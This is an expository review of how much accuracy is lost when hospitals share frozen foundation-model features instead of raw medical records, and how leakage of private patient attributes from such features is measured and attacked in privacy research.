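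Training on labels doesn't necessarily make an encoder narrow if the labels are varied enough. In Li and colleagues' X-ray study, Ark+, which learned from the labels of many public X-ray collections, had the highest score for collapsed lungs among frozen encoders, at 0.964. RAD-DINO, which used no labels, reached 0.915. But public collections often label collapsed lungs, so Ark+ had probably already trained on this task.

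In the X-ray study, Li and colleagues also tested outlining, which requires locating something as well as detecting it. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which measures how well two areas overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). This time the classifier did get the patch features. Frozen encoders scored 0.890 to 0.942 for the heart, but only 0.219 to 0.433 for a collapsed lung. An encoder that is very good at recognising a collapsed lung can still be bad at locating it.

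### Sites differ, and small groups can lose most

A fixed encoder processes every hospital's records in the same way, but the records differ because hospitals have different scanners, use different billing codes and treat different patients.

In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) took an encoder trained on patient histories from Stanford, ran it on records from Columbia University's medical centre in New York, and trained a classifier on the resulting features. The classifier consistently did worse than one using the same type of encoder trained at Columbia, and it also did worse than an ordinary model trained on Columbia's raw records. The classifier was trained on Columbia patients in every case, so the loss must have come from the encoder. One likely reason is that the two hospitals record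 care differently. Columbia averages 118.4 distinct events a year, and Stanford averages 28.6.

This result comes from only one encoder and one pair of hospitals, but it is a concern for groups of hospitals that want to share features from health records. If they all run the same encoder, most will be using one trained on records from patients elsewhere.

Even when an encoder works reasonably well at every site, a classifier trained on one site's features may not work on another's. Ammeling and colleagues trained classifiers on one type of tumour and tested them on four others, with samples from dogs and humans and images from several scanners. With frozen pathology encoders, the AUROC fell from 0.76–0.79 on the tumour type used for training to 0.61–0.66 on the others. The retrained ResNet50's AUROC fell by a similar amount, from 0.87 to 0.74. Pooling features from all five types should reduce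 this loss, because the classifier would then be trained on examples of each.

Frozen encoders don't always lose more accuracy than retrained networks on new data. In *Beyond Classification*, Banerjee, Teimoury and colleagues (2026) tested models on finding dividing cells in whole regions of tissue. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the dividing cells with few false alarms. After training on seven tumour types, the best frozen encoder scored 0.772 and the best retrained network 0.792. On a separate collection of 71 breast cancers, the frozen encoder scored 0.735 and the retrained network 0.719. The differences between the two models are within the margin of error in both tests.

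A classifier can do badly on a small group of patients at every site without much effect on its average performance. Li and colleagues took the quarter of their 2,379 collapsed-lung X-rays with the smallest collapses, and compared patients who had a chest tube with those who didn't. When a tube was visible, a classifier using embeddings from one encoder, MedImageInsight, found 96.7% of these small collapses. Without a tube, no classifier using a frozen encoder did better than guessing. The classifiers had apparently learned to spot the tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Patients without a tube would benefit most from a working detector, because their collapsed lung may have gone unnoticed. There were only 138 of them, under 6% of the positive cases, and MedImageInsight's overall AUROC was still 0.958.

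The chest tube is also the private attribute in He and colleagues' study. Some of the accuracy a hospital loses by hiding the tube may have come from detecting the tube rather than from diagnostic skill.

Frozen encoders are also weaker on rare diseases. Jeanselme and colleagues found that they offered little advantage for ischaemic stroke and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, each of which affected fewer than 1% of patients. An encoder trained on few examples of a disease may not learn to represent it. In the same study, frozen encoders performed more evenly than models trained on raw records across groups defined by race, gender or how often people use health care, although many records lacked the information needed to assign patients to groups.

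### The encoder stays frozen

A hospital that has the images can fine-tune a foundation model, training the encoder as well as the classifier for its task. A recipient that has only features can't do this, because it has no records to run through the changed encoder. Split learning avoids this problem by training the encoder over the network, which requires additional communication.

Many researchers freeze the encoder even when they have the images. A microscope slide has thousands of tiles, and *WILSON* (2026) points out that fine-tuning through all of them takes a lot of computing. Freezing also helps avoid overfitting when there are few labels, according to the review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025). These studies let us estimate how much accuracy a recipient loses by having only the features.

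| Task and data | Measure | Frozen encoder | Trained in full | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung or not (4,758 X-rays) | AUROC | 0.964 (Ark+) | 0.965 (Ark+) | Li and colleagues |
| Enlarged heart or not (5,000 X-rays) | AUROC | 0.945 (MedImageInsight) | 0.937 (MedImageInsight) | Li and colleagues |
| Outline of a collapsed lung (2,379 X-rays) | Dice | 0.433 (Ark+) | 0.478 (SegFormer) | Li and colleagues |
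| Dividing cell or lookalike (72,845 cells) | AUROC | 0.85 (Virchow2) | 0.87 (ResNet50) | Ammeling and colleagues |
| Finding dividing cells (475 slides) | F1 | 0.772 (H-optimus-0) | 0.792 (ResNet-50) | Banerjee and colleagues |

The best frozen encoders lose little or no accuracy on questions about the whole X-ray, but they lose more when the answer depends on fine detail. Weaker encoders gain more from fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning SigLIP2, which was trained on general images, raised its score for detecting an enlarged heart from 0.866 to 0.919. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders at only a thousandth of the classifier's learning rate, so more aggressive fine-tuning might have improved accuracy further.

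Other studies found modest gains from fine-tuning. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), it raised the average score of ten encoders on a set of slide-level tasks from 54.9 to 56.6. In *WILSON*, it raised accuracy in classifying tissue subtypes from 0.617 to 0.637. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) reports that frozen embeddings were competitive on lung CT scans, but that fine-tuning improved results on every task, especially those involving cancer.

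A small adjustment to the encoder can be enough. Ammeling and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small corrections to them, usually less than 5% of the weights. On unfamiliar tumours, this raised the AUROC of the encoder H-optimus-0 from 0.66 to 0.88, well above the retrained ResNet50. Training these corrections still requires the images, so the recipient can't do it alone. The sites could train them together by federated learning and then share features from the adjusted encoder, though these features might be less useful for other tasks.

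In health records, frozen encoders sometimes do better than full training. Jeanselme and colleagues compared six of them with models trained directly on the raw records, for 14 tasks such as predicting a stroke or a return to hospital. The records came from Columbia and from MIMIC-IV, a public collection from a Boston hospital, and covered more than 6 million patients. When only a few patients had labels, the best encoder beat the best raw-data model on all but the rare conditions. (Choosing the best of six encoders for each task flatters them somewhat.)

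The encoders' advantage over raw-data models usually shrank as the number of labelled patients grew from 100 to 100,000. At 100,000, Jeanselme and colleagues ranked the six encoders and the best raw-data model by how well they separated patients who would have the outcome from those who wouldn't. At Columbia, an encoder called MOTOR had an average rank of 1.79, compared with 3.57 for the raw-data model, but four of the six encoders ranked worse than the raw-data model. MOTOR was worse than the raw-data model at estimating probabilities, with an average rank of 4.71 against 3.00. This matters if a doctor needs to know whether a patient's risk is 5% or 15%, not only whom to see first.

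Fine-tuning didn't reliably help. Jeanselme and colleagues tried it on three tasks where at least one frozen encoder had done worse than the raw-data model, and it often failed to make up the difference even with 100,000 labelled patients. For stroke in MIMIC-IV, it made the predictions worse. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) cites earlier work in which MOTOR did about as well frozen as fine-tuned. These encoders may never have captured the missing information during pretraining, or the fine-tuning may have overfitted.

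These good results depended on first training each encoder on many unlabelled records from the hospital where it was tested, which many groups of hospitals can't do. The encoder from Stanford, which is closer to what most hospitals in such a group would have, performed worse than the model trained on raw data.

### How to measure the loss fairly

A fair test needs at least three models: one trained on the pooled records, one on the pooled features, and one on a single site's records. If their scores are A_raw, A_feat and A_site, then A_raw − A_feat is the loss from using features, and A_feat − A_site is the gain from collaborating. In the handwritten-digit experiment with data collaboration, the loss was 0.8 percentage points and the gain was 17.3. A hospital deciding whether to join will probably care more about the gain. Once the sites add a privacy protection, they can test a fourth model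 trained with it and subtract its score from A_feat to find the accuracy lost to the protection alone.

Researchers should test all the models on the same patients so they can compare results patient by patient, which makes small differences easier to detect than comparing two separate averages. No patient should appear in both the training and test data. FOUND-AF (2026), a comparison of encoders for heart recordings, puts each recording in either the training or the test set, which prevents overlap only if no patient contributed more than one recording. The encoder's original training data shouldn't include the test patients either, but this is hard to guarantee with public models. CheXagent, one of the encoders in the X-ray study, had already been trained on the collapsed-lung images.

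The choice of raw-data baseline can decide the result, and a weak one can make features look good. In the X-ray study, frozen Ark+ beat a network trained from scratch by about 0.08 on collapsed lungs, but fine-tuned Ark+ beat frozen Ark+ by 0.001. In Ammeling and colleagues' test, the best frozen encoder lost to ResNet50 by 0.02 but beat ViT-H, a much larger network trained in full, by 0.07. A fair baseline should start from pretrained weights if the features come from a pretrained model, and should get as much tuning as the feature-based model.

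Results by subgroup can reveal shortcuts like the chest tube. Take the 1,000 invented patients from the first section, and suppose the features show only who had treatment S and nothing else about the diagnosis. The recipient scores treated patients 1 and untreated patients 0. He and colleagues split an AUROC according to which groups the two patients in each pair come from:

| Patient with the diagnosis | Patient without it | Share of pairs | AUROC |
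|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | Untreated | 64% | 1 |
| Treated | Treated | 16% | 0.5 |
| Untreated | Untreated | 16% | 0.5 |
| Untreated | Treated | 4% | 0 |

The weighted average is 0.64 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0 = 0.8, which looks respectable even though the model does no better than chance among patients with the same treatment status. A test at a hospital that treats patients differently might also expose the problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that success on well-curated benchmarks can hide weaknesses that appear in more varied clinical settings.

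Finally, the test should include both linear and nonlinear recipients, because a linear model can miss information that a nonlinear one finds. Muthyala and colleagues blurred an 8 × 8 pixel square in an X-ray and gave two models the raw pixels around it. The linear model had an AUROC of 0.498, and a neural network had 0.983. Models that receive features can have the same problem. In *Attention-based multiple instance learning for predominant growth pattern prediction in lung adenocarcinoma* (2026), the same frozen general-purpose encoder scored 0.338 when every tile of a slide counted equally and 0.594 when a small network learned which tiles to weight most heavily.

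## How is the leakage of a private attribute measured?

Researchers usually measure leakage by trying to infer the private attribute S from the features Z and seeing how well the attack works. The attack is fairly easy to run, but its score is harder to interpret, because a serious leak can produce a low score and some high scores can be harmless.

### The attack test

He and colleagues tested chest X-ray embeddings with a procedure that would suit most kinds of features:

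1. Divide the patients into three groups: one for the site, one for the attacker and one for the final test. Keep all of a patient's images in the same group.
2. If the site plans to protect its features, fit the protection on the site's group only, then apply it to everyone.
3. Give the attacker the protected features of its own group, along with each patient's S.
4. Train several attackers on this data, including a linear one (such as logistic regression) and a nonlinear one (such as a small neural network).
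5. Hold back some of the attacker's patients and use them to choose the best attacker.
6. Score that attacker on the test patients, whose S it has never seen.

This attacker represents a participating hospital. If a patient's images appeared in both the training and test groups, the attacker could do well by recognising the patient, and the test would be a poor measure of the risk to patients the attacker had not seen. The site needs a separate group of patients because a protection can work perfectly on the patients it was fitted to and less well on others.

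Stadler and colleagues define leakage in terms of a Bayes-optimal attacker, which knows all the relevant probabilities and always makes the best possible guess. This is the right attacker in theory, but nobody can build one for real X-rays, so researchers use trained models as attackers instead.

### What the attacker could have guessed anyway

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis, 2025) gives the example of an attack that predicts the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy. If 98% of construction workers are men, anyone could match this by always guessing "male", and the attack reveals nothing about any individual.

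An attack score therefore needs a baseline. The simplest is the majority guess, which gives everyone the most common value of S. A stricter one is imputation, which here means guessing S from the task label. In the example of 1,000 patients, the majority guess is right 50% of the time and imputation 80%. An attack with 80% accuracy beats the majority guess by 30 percentage points but does no better than guessing from the diagnosis alone.

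In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions. They state the general rule that the right baseline is the same attacker with the same knowledge but without the extra signal.

Weak baselines have misled researchers before. Francis recounts a dispute over the 2010 US census. In 2019, John Abowd of the Census Bureau reported that an attack on published tables could correctly reconstruct 46% of the population's records. Two critics then got similar results by assigning attributes at random from national statistics. The Bureau also reported success at inferring people's race and ethnicity, but Francis did better by assigning everyone the majority race and ethnicity of their census block. In 2023, the Bureau set aside people who belonged to their block's majority and found that it could infer the race and ethnicity of 0.3% of the population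 with 95% precision. This is a much smaller claim, though still worrying for the people concerned.

When Y and S are both yes-or-no, the AUROC of the imputation baseline has a simple formula. Let β = P(Y=1|S=1) − P(Y=1|S=0), the difference in how common the diagnosis is among treated and untreated patients. The AUROC is the probability that the attacker, given one treated and one untreated patient, correctly identifies the treated one. The attacker chooses the patient with the diagnosis, or guesses at random if both or neither have it. The probability that only the treated patient has the diagnosis, minus the probability that only the untreated one does, is β, so the AUROC is 1/2 + β/2. If β is negative, the attacker can reverse the guess, so in general the AUROC is 1/2 + |β|/2.

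In the example, β = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which gives the same AUROC of 0.8 as counting the pairs. He and colleagues call this AUROC the imputation ceiling. They proved that no attacker can exceed it if Z adds nothing to what Y reveals about S. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, unless sampling error explains the excess.

Stadler and colleagues measure the gain over imputation in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the attacker's accuracy with the features divided by its accuracy without them. If an attacker guesses the attribute correctly 80% of the time from the label alone and 88% of the time from the label and the features, the gain is log₂(0.88/0.80), or about 0.14 bits. A gain this small still means 40% fewer wrong guesses, and even a perfect attacker would gain only log₂(1/0.80), or about 0.32 bits.

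### Conditional AUROC

Falling below the ceiling doesn't prove that features are safe. Suppose a site releases one number per patient, Z = Y XOR S (exclusive or), which is 1 if the patient has the diagnosis or had the treatment but not both, and 0 otherwise.

| | Had treatment S | No treatment S |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis Y | Z = 0 (400 patients) | Z = 1 (100 patients) |
| No diagnosis | Z = 1 (100 patients) | Z = 0 (400 patients) |

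Half of the 800 patients with Z = 0 had the treatment, as did half of the 200 with Z = 1. An attacker who sees only Z therefore learns nothing about treatment and gets an AUROC of 0.5, far below the ceiling of 0.8. But an attacker who also knows the diagnosis can read every patient's treatment from the table. This assumption is realistic because training releases often include the diagnosis.

Conditional AUROC catches this kind of leak by comparing treated and untreated patients only if they have the same diagnosis. The diagnosis can't help the attacker tell them apart, so any success must come from the features. The formula is

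AUROC_cond = v₁ · AUROC(patients with Y=1) + v₀ · AUROC(patients with Y=0),

where each weight v is that group's share of the same-diagnosis pairs. In the example, each group has 400 × 100 = 40,000 pairs, so both weights are 0.5. The XOR feature gets a conditional AUROC of 1, and imputation gets 0.5.

The attacker must be able to weight Z differently for each diagnosis. A linear attacker that receives Z and Y gives Z the same weight for every patient. With the XOR feature, it ranks one diagnosis group perfectly and the other exactly backwards, so its conditional AUROC is 0.5. He and colleagues therefore recommend nonlinear attackers and separate scores for each group.

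Real features rarely hide a private attribute this neatly, but the ordinary AUROC has the same weakness. Only 32% of the treated–untreated pairs in the example share a diagnosis, so the score mostly depends on how the attacker ranks patients with different diagnoses. An attacker can rank those pairs badly and still use the features to separate patients within each group, as He and colleagues found when they audited protected chest X-ray embeddings.

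Conditional AUROC can also detect leaks that don't change accuracy. Suppose the features split the 500 patients with the diagnosis into two halves. In one half, 240 of 250 had the treatment, and in the other, 160 of 250 did. The best guess for every patient is still "treated", so accuracy stays at 80% and the gain is 0 bits. But the attacker is now 96% sure that each patient in the first half was treated, and the AUROC among the 500 patients is 0.75.

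### A few exposed people

An AUROC is an average over pairs, so it can hide a severe leak that affects few people. If the features identify 10 of the 500 treated patients with certainty and carry no information about anyone else, the AUROC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, which most readers would interpret as no leak.

Precision and recall describe such attacks better. Precision is the share of the attacker's accusations that are correct, and recall is the share of the people with S whom the attacker finds. Here the attacker can accuse just ten people, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 2%. Francis points to a well-known attack on Netflix data that identified only 2 of its 50 targets with high confidence. For attacks on moderately anonymised tables, Francis compared a measure that uses both precision and recall with an earlier one based on accuracy. In over a quarter of the attacks,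 the new measure correctly indicated a risk that the earlier one did not.

### Are these attacks only imputation?

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argued that much of the published evidence for attribute inference did not demonstrate it. They studied attacks on trained models, where the attacker knows everything in a person's record except S. A typical attack fills in each possible value of S, runs the model on each version, and picks the value that makes the model most confident in the person's true Y.

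One study compared attacks that infer a private attribute with baselines on US census records and Texas hospital records. Three of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value in three of the four tests. For race in the census data, that guess was right 78% of the time, while two of the attacks were right only 6% of the time. The best attack reached 83%, but it combined the model's output with imputation, which reached 82% without the model.

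Jayaraman and Evans also found exceptions. They asked attackers to name the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic, and varied how many similar records the attackers already had. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so random guessing would have a precision of about 0.28.

| Attacker | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
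| Imputation plus the model's predictions | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Imputation plus the model's internal values | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

An attacker who already has plenty of data learns almost nothing more from the model, but one with little data can learn a lot from its internal values. Jayaraman and Evans think the model mostly reveals patterns in the population rather than facts about the people whose records trained it. They still count this as a privacy risk if it helps someone make better guesses about individuals.

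Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, replied that the imputation baseline is often unrealistically strong, because it assumes the attacker has a sample that closely resembles the private data. They tested this on Adult, an older set of census records in which 52% of people had the private attribute. When only 10% or 20% of the people in the attacker's sample had it, imputation did worse than two attacks on the model, which were right about 70% of the time. A larger sample with the same bias didn't fix this.

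Kabir and colleagues also argued that overall averages hide vulnerable groups. The accuracy of their better attack rose from 70.6% to 81.7% when they selected the most exposed tenth of the Adult records. However, imputation with a perfectly matched sample reached 81.5% on the tenth it ranked as most exposed, so this doesn't show that the model revealed anything beyond population patterns. In a larger census collection, the attack beat perfectly matched imputation on the most exposed twentieth of records, by 73.8% to 66.9%. But the researchers had set the strength of the link between S and Y in each state themselves, so the result shows only that such groups can exist and doesn't establish how common they are.

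*A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) changes the test so that imputation can't beat random guessing. Before producing the release, the tester replaces the target's S with a random value, which breaks any link between S and the rest of that person's record. Any score better than random guessing must then come from the release. This works well when S is a column in a table. It is much harder to do with X-rays, where the tester would have to add or remove a chest tube convincingly.

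For shared features, this debate is mainly useful for deciding how to score an attack. It doesn't imply that the attack will fail, because the attackers in these model studies have to guess S and see how the model's output changes, whereas a recipient of features has numbers computed from the person's actual record. If the record shows a chest tube, the features may well encode that too.

### When nobody has named the attribute

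The scores so far require someone to choose S. Researchers also use broader measures that cover the whole record X.

| Measure | What it asks | Value if nothing leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | How much uncertainty about the record do the features remove, on average? | 0 bits |
| Maximal leakage | By what factor can the features improve a guess about anything in the record? | 0 bits |
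| Reconstruction error | How different is a rebuilt record from the original? | The error from always guessing the average record |
| Guesswork | How many guesses does it take to match one record to its features? | About 10,000, if there are 10,000 records |

Mutual information is I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), where the entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about the record in bits and H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty left after seeing the features. The same formula works with S in place of X. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) points out that mutual information doesn't account for the attacker's probability of guessing correctly.

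*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) shows that mutual information can be a badly misleading measure of leakage. In one example, a record consists of 64 random bits. Encoder A releases the whole record if its numerical value is divisible by 8, and otherwise sends a fixed signal. Encoder B always releases the first nine bits. The mutual information between the record and the output is 8.17 bits for A and 9 bits for B, so A looks slightly safer. But A exposes the entire record one time in eight, while someone who sees B's output has only a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing the rest.

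Issa and colleagues propose maximal leakage instead. It considers every attribute an attacker might want to guess, including those that depend on the record only partly by chance, and takes the largest factor by which seeing Z can multiply the probability of a correct guess. The logarithm of this factor has a simple formula:

L(X→Z) = log₂ Σ_z max_x P(Z=z | X=x).

Maximal leakage is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over the possible outputs z, where each term is the probability of z given the record most likely to produce it. If the record is a single bit and the encoder reports it truthfully three times out of four, the sum is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, so the leakage is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. If the bit is a fair coin toss, the attacker's chance of guessing it rises from 1/2 to 3/4, which is a factor of 1.5. For the 64-bit record, maximal leakage is about 61 bits for encoder A and 9 bits for encoder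 B, so it is correctly higher for A, the dangerous encoder. Stadler and colleagues use a version that conditions on Y in their proof that useful features can't hide every attribute.

Maximal leakage is less helpful for comparing ordinary embeddings. If an encoder involves no randomness, its maximal leakage depends only on how many different outputs it can produce. A foundation model gives almost every X-ray a different embedding, so its maximal leakage is near the highest possible value, whether or not the embedding makes a chest tube easy to detect. Maximal leakage is also hard to estimate from data, because the number of samples needed grows without limit as the rarest record becomes rarer.

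Mutual information can also understate the harm to one person, because it averages over outputs. Suppose a patient's record is equally likely to be any of 1,000 possibilities, and the encoder releases the full record one time in 1,000 and a blank otherwise. The mutual information is 0.01 bits and the maximal leakage is about 1 bit. Pointwise maximal leakage, which *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) describes, measures the leakage from each output separately. When the full record is released, it is about 10 bits, which is all the information in the record.

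### A bad copy can still give the record away

Reconstruction error is usually the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images. A large error doesn't guarantee privacy, although people often take it as evidence of it. Issa and colleagues give a clear counterexample in which an encoder releases either a black-and-white image or its negative, with equal probability. If the original pixels are random, an attacker's best single guess gets half of them wrong on average, which is no better than guessing blindly. But the attacker can recover the image exactly within two tries by guessing the released image and then its negative.

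Images that people can't recognise aren't necessarily safe from computers. *Syfer* (Yala, Quach and colleagues, 2022) reports that machine-learning attacks could still re-identify images that earlier methods had distorted to stop people recognising them. A rebuilt X-ray can be too blurred for a doctor to use and still show the patient's sex or a chest tube. One way to check for such leaks is to run the attack test on the rebuilt images.

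A small error, on the other hand, can overstate the leakage. Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues (2023) point out in *PEOPL* that anyone who knows a dataset consists of chest X-rays already knows that most of the images show 24 ribs. An attacker who redraws the ribs has learned nothing about the patient. An evaluation should therefore compare the attacker's copies with the average X-ray, and with the average for each diagnosis if the release includes Y.

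Studies also use different scales. Oksuz and colleagues warn against ranking an attack with an AUROC of 0.93 against one that produces images with a similarity score of 0.90, because the two numbers measure different things.

### Guesswork

Guesswork measures re-identification. In Yala and colleagues' version, the attacker has all n original images and all n encoded ones but doesn't know which belong together. The attacker also knows the random process the site used to choose its encoder, but not which encoder the site got. The attacker lists all n² possible pairs from most to least likely, and the guesswork is the position of the first correct pair. A guesswork of 1 means the attacker's most confident guess was right. Blind guessing gives an average of (n² + 1)/(n + 1), or about 9,999 for 10,000 images.

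Giving the attacker the original images is a cautious assumption, but average guesswork can still be misleading. Yala and colleagues give an example with two images and two possible encoders. One encoder, which the site picks with probability 2/3, turns image 1 into code 1 and image 2 into code 2. The other swaps the codes. The attacker lists both of the likelier encoder's image-code pairs first, so the guesswork is 1 if the site picked that encoder and 3 if it didn't. The average is 5/3, the same as for blind guessing, even though the attacker's first guess is right two times out of three instead of half the time.

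The average number of guesses an attacker needs can hide leakage in a large share of releases. If the attacker finds a match immediately in half of all releases and needs 20,000 guesses in the other half, the average is about 10,000, which looks like perfect protection. Issa and colleagues note that this measure can make obviously insecure systems look secure. A better measure is how often the attacker succeeds within the first few guesses. A high average also doesn't rule out attribute inference, which can succeed without re-identification.

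### A failed attack is only a lower bound

Leakage depends on how well the best possible attacker could infer the private attribute, but a test covers only the attackers someone has tried. If the best attacker tested has a conditional AUROC of 0.6, the true leakage is at least that high, apart from sampling error, and a better attacker might reach 0.9. If every attacker tested does no better than chance, the lower bound is 0.5, which random guessing would achieve anyway.

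Testing with a weak attacker can greatly understate leakage. In tests by He and colleagues on protected embeddings of face photographs, linear attackers had average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. Attackers can also fail because they have too few examples, poor tuning or no access to Y, and a real attacker may have none of these problems.

Esfahanizadeh and colleagues describe the same effect mathematically. Let P be the correct probability that a site used each possible secret encoder, given everything the attacker has seen, and let Q be the probability a flawed attacker assigns to each. The attacker's uncertainty, measured by the cross-entropy −Σ P log₂ Q, is never lower than the true entropy −Σ P log₂ P. If the correct probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 but the attacker thinks both encoders are equally likely, its uncertainty is 1 bit instead of 0.47,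 so testing with this attacker makes the secret look about twice as safe as it is. They tested their own method against several attacks, but they warn that the results don't guarantee privacy against all attackers and that nobody should use the method on sensitive data yet.

With a small test group, chance can make the measured leakage too high or too low. In the New Zealand X-ray collection, each of He and colleagues' test groups had only 34 images that showed a chest tube but no collapsed lung, so a few lucky guesses could noticeably change the score. To estimate how high an attack could score by chance, they used a permutation test, which repeats the attack after breaking the link between the features and S. Based on this test, they counted a conditional AUROC as a leak only if it was above 0.578. A score of 0.56 would have been inconclusive, so it could not have been used as evidence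 that the features were safe.

An upper bound on leakage requires a proof about the encoder. For example, an encoder that can output only eight different values has a maximal leakage of at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. This means that seeing the output can multiply any attacker's chance of correctly guessing a fact about the record by at most eight.

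## What do unprotected features reveal?

Ordinary embeddings come with no such proof, so researchers attack them to find out what they leak. Attackers have inferred people's sex, race and past treatment from features meant for other purposes, and have matched brain scans taken years apart. Attempts to rebuild the original record have had much more mixed results.

### Attributes the task never needed

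Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, coined the term "overlearning" for when a network learns to recognise attributes that its task doesn't require. They trained small networks on simple tasks and took the features from the last hidden layer, which were only 64 numbers for a face photograph. The attacker could run the encoder and had its own labelled examples, half as many as the network was trained on. The last two columns give the attacker's accuracy without and with the features.

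| What the network was trained to predict | What the attacker inferred | Always giving the most common answer | Using the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Race | 43% | 62% |
| Gender, from a face (another collection) | Which of 500 people it was | 1% | 34% |
| Indoors or outdoors | Which of 365 types of scene | 1% | 31% |
| Age, from a tweet | Which of 151 authors wrote it | 7% | 38% |
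| Mortality risk, from medical records | Age group | 16% | 33% |
| Identity, from a face | Whether two faces came from the same photo | 69% | 88% |

Imputation explains little of this, because the task labels were only weakly related to the private attributes. Knowing someone's gender still leaves hundreds of the 500 candidates, yet the features from a gender classifier could be used to identify the right person a third of the time.

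Song and Shmatikov then retrained the gender classifier on faces of a single race and tested it on faces of four races. Its features revealed race with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as before. So a site can't rule out a leak by checking that an attribute never varied in the encoder's training data.

### Race, sex and treatment in medical embeddings

Medical images contain information about patients beyond the diagnosis. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) studied how well networks can predict a patient's race from such images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that other researchers have predicted race accurately from chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. Those networks had the images themselves, so the results don't measure what an embedding leaks, but they do show that the images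 contain information about race that an encoder could pass on.

The confounders study tried the same with ultrasound videos of the heart. Its networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. They were worse at predicting race, especially at institutions other than the one they were trained at. They probably predicted race from traits that happened to be more common in one racial group in the training population. Such a prediction can still be right about a particular patient, but an attacker who trains a network on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's.

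The chest-tube study by He and colleagues measured what foundation-model embeddings leak before any protection is added. The encoder, RAD-DINO, turned each X-ray into 768 numbers. An attacker who had the embeddings but not the diagnosis could detect a chest tube with an AUROC of 0.934. Knowing only the true diagnosis would have given 0.886, so the embeddings must reveal more about treatment than the diagnosis does. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUROC was still 0.870.

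A recipient may not even need examples of patients with tubes. He and colleagues trained a linear classifier only to detect a collapsed lung, then used its scores to predict which patients had a tube. The AUROC was 0.909, also above 0.886. This classifier had apparently relied on the chest-tube shortcut too, so a recipient who follows the rules can accidentally build a fairly good detector of the private attribute.

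Bajar and colleagues tested whether brain MRI embeddings reveal a patient's sex. They ran five public encoders on two collections of scans and trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, on the embeddings of patients whose sex was known. Brain-MRI-SSL's embeddings gave the highest balanced accuracy on new patients, 91% on one collection and 95% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. DINO-ViT, which was trained only on everyday photographs, gave 79% and 87%. The training and test patients came from the same collection, so an attacker with scans from another hospital might do worse.

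The lowest scores, 68% and 69%, came from an encoder called AnatCL. These scores don't show that AnatCL is safe, because a different attack might do better. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) improved an attribute inference attack on ordinary image classification. The attack was right 50% of the time at first, and 89% of the time after they estimated how common the attribute was in the model's training data and used the estimate to build a balanced set of examples for the attacker.

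### Why networks learn what nobody asked for

Training a network to predict Y doesn't penalize other information in its features. Suppose Z consists of two numbers, one that predicts the diagnosis and one that depends on the patient's sex. The classifier can give the second number a weight of zero and predict just as well as without it. Training therefore doesn't remove the second number, because doing so wouldn't reduce the loss.

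That explains why an attribute survives in the features, but not how it got there. Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained for the original task with networks trained to predict the private attribute. Early in training, the lower layers, those closest to the image, learned very similar features in both. This makes sense if both tasks need the same basic shapes and textures. In one of the two face collections, even the higher layers were similar.

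Song and Shmatikov suspect that varied training data makes overlearning worse. They trained one gender classifier on photographs of 500 people and another on an equal number of photographs of only 50 people, and found that the first moved further from its random starting point. This result fits their suspicion but doesn't test it directly, because they didn't compare how much the two classifiers leaked.

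Foundation models are often trained without a narrow task. In contrastive learning, a common training method, the network learns to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same scan and dissimilar embeddings to different scans. Anything that distinguishes one scan from another can help with this, including the shape of the patient's brain.

Sending features from a deeper layer might reduce the leak or make it worse. Each layer computes its output from the previous one, so a deeper layer can't contain more information about S than an earlier one, and an ideal attacker would never do better with deeper features. But a real attacker might, because the network has already turned millions of pixels into more useful quantities.

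Song and Shmatikov's main attack worked on the last hidden layer, so depth alone didn't prevent the leak. They also reused layers of a gender classifier in a network that recognises individuals, and compared it with one trained from scratch on the same small dataset. Reusing only the first layer raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, the first three by 7.4, and all five by 4.5. They had trained the last layer to hide identity, which may explain some of the drop from 7.4 to 4.5. The first layer helped least even though it is closest to the image, so these gains measure how easily an attacker can use the features, not how much information they contain.

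### Rebuilding the record

An attacker can also rebuild a record by searching, without training a decoder. The attacker guesses a record, runs the encoder on it, and adjusts the guess until the resulting features match the shared ones. This requires the ability to run the encoder, whereas an attacker who has enough pairs of records and features from elsewhere can train a decoder without running the encoder.

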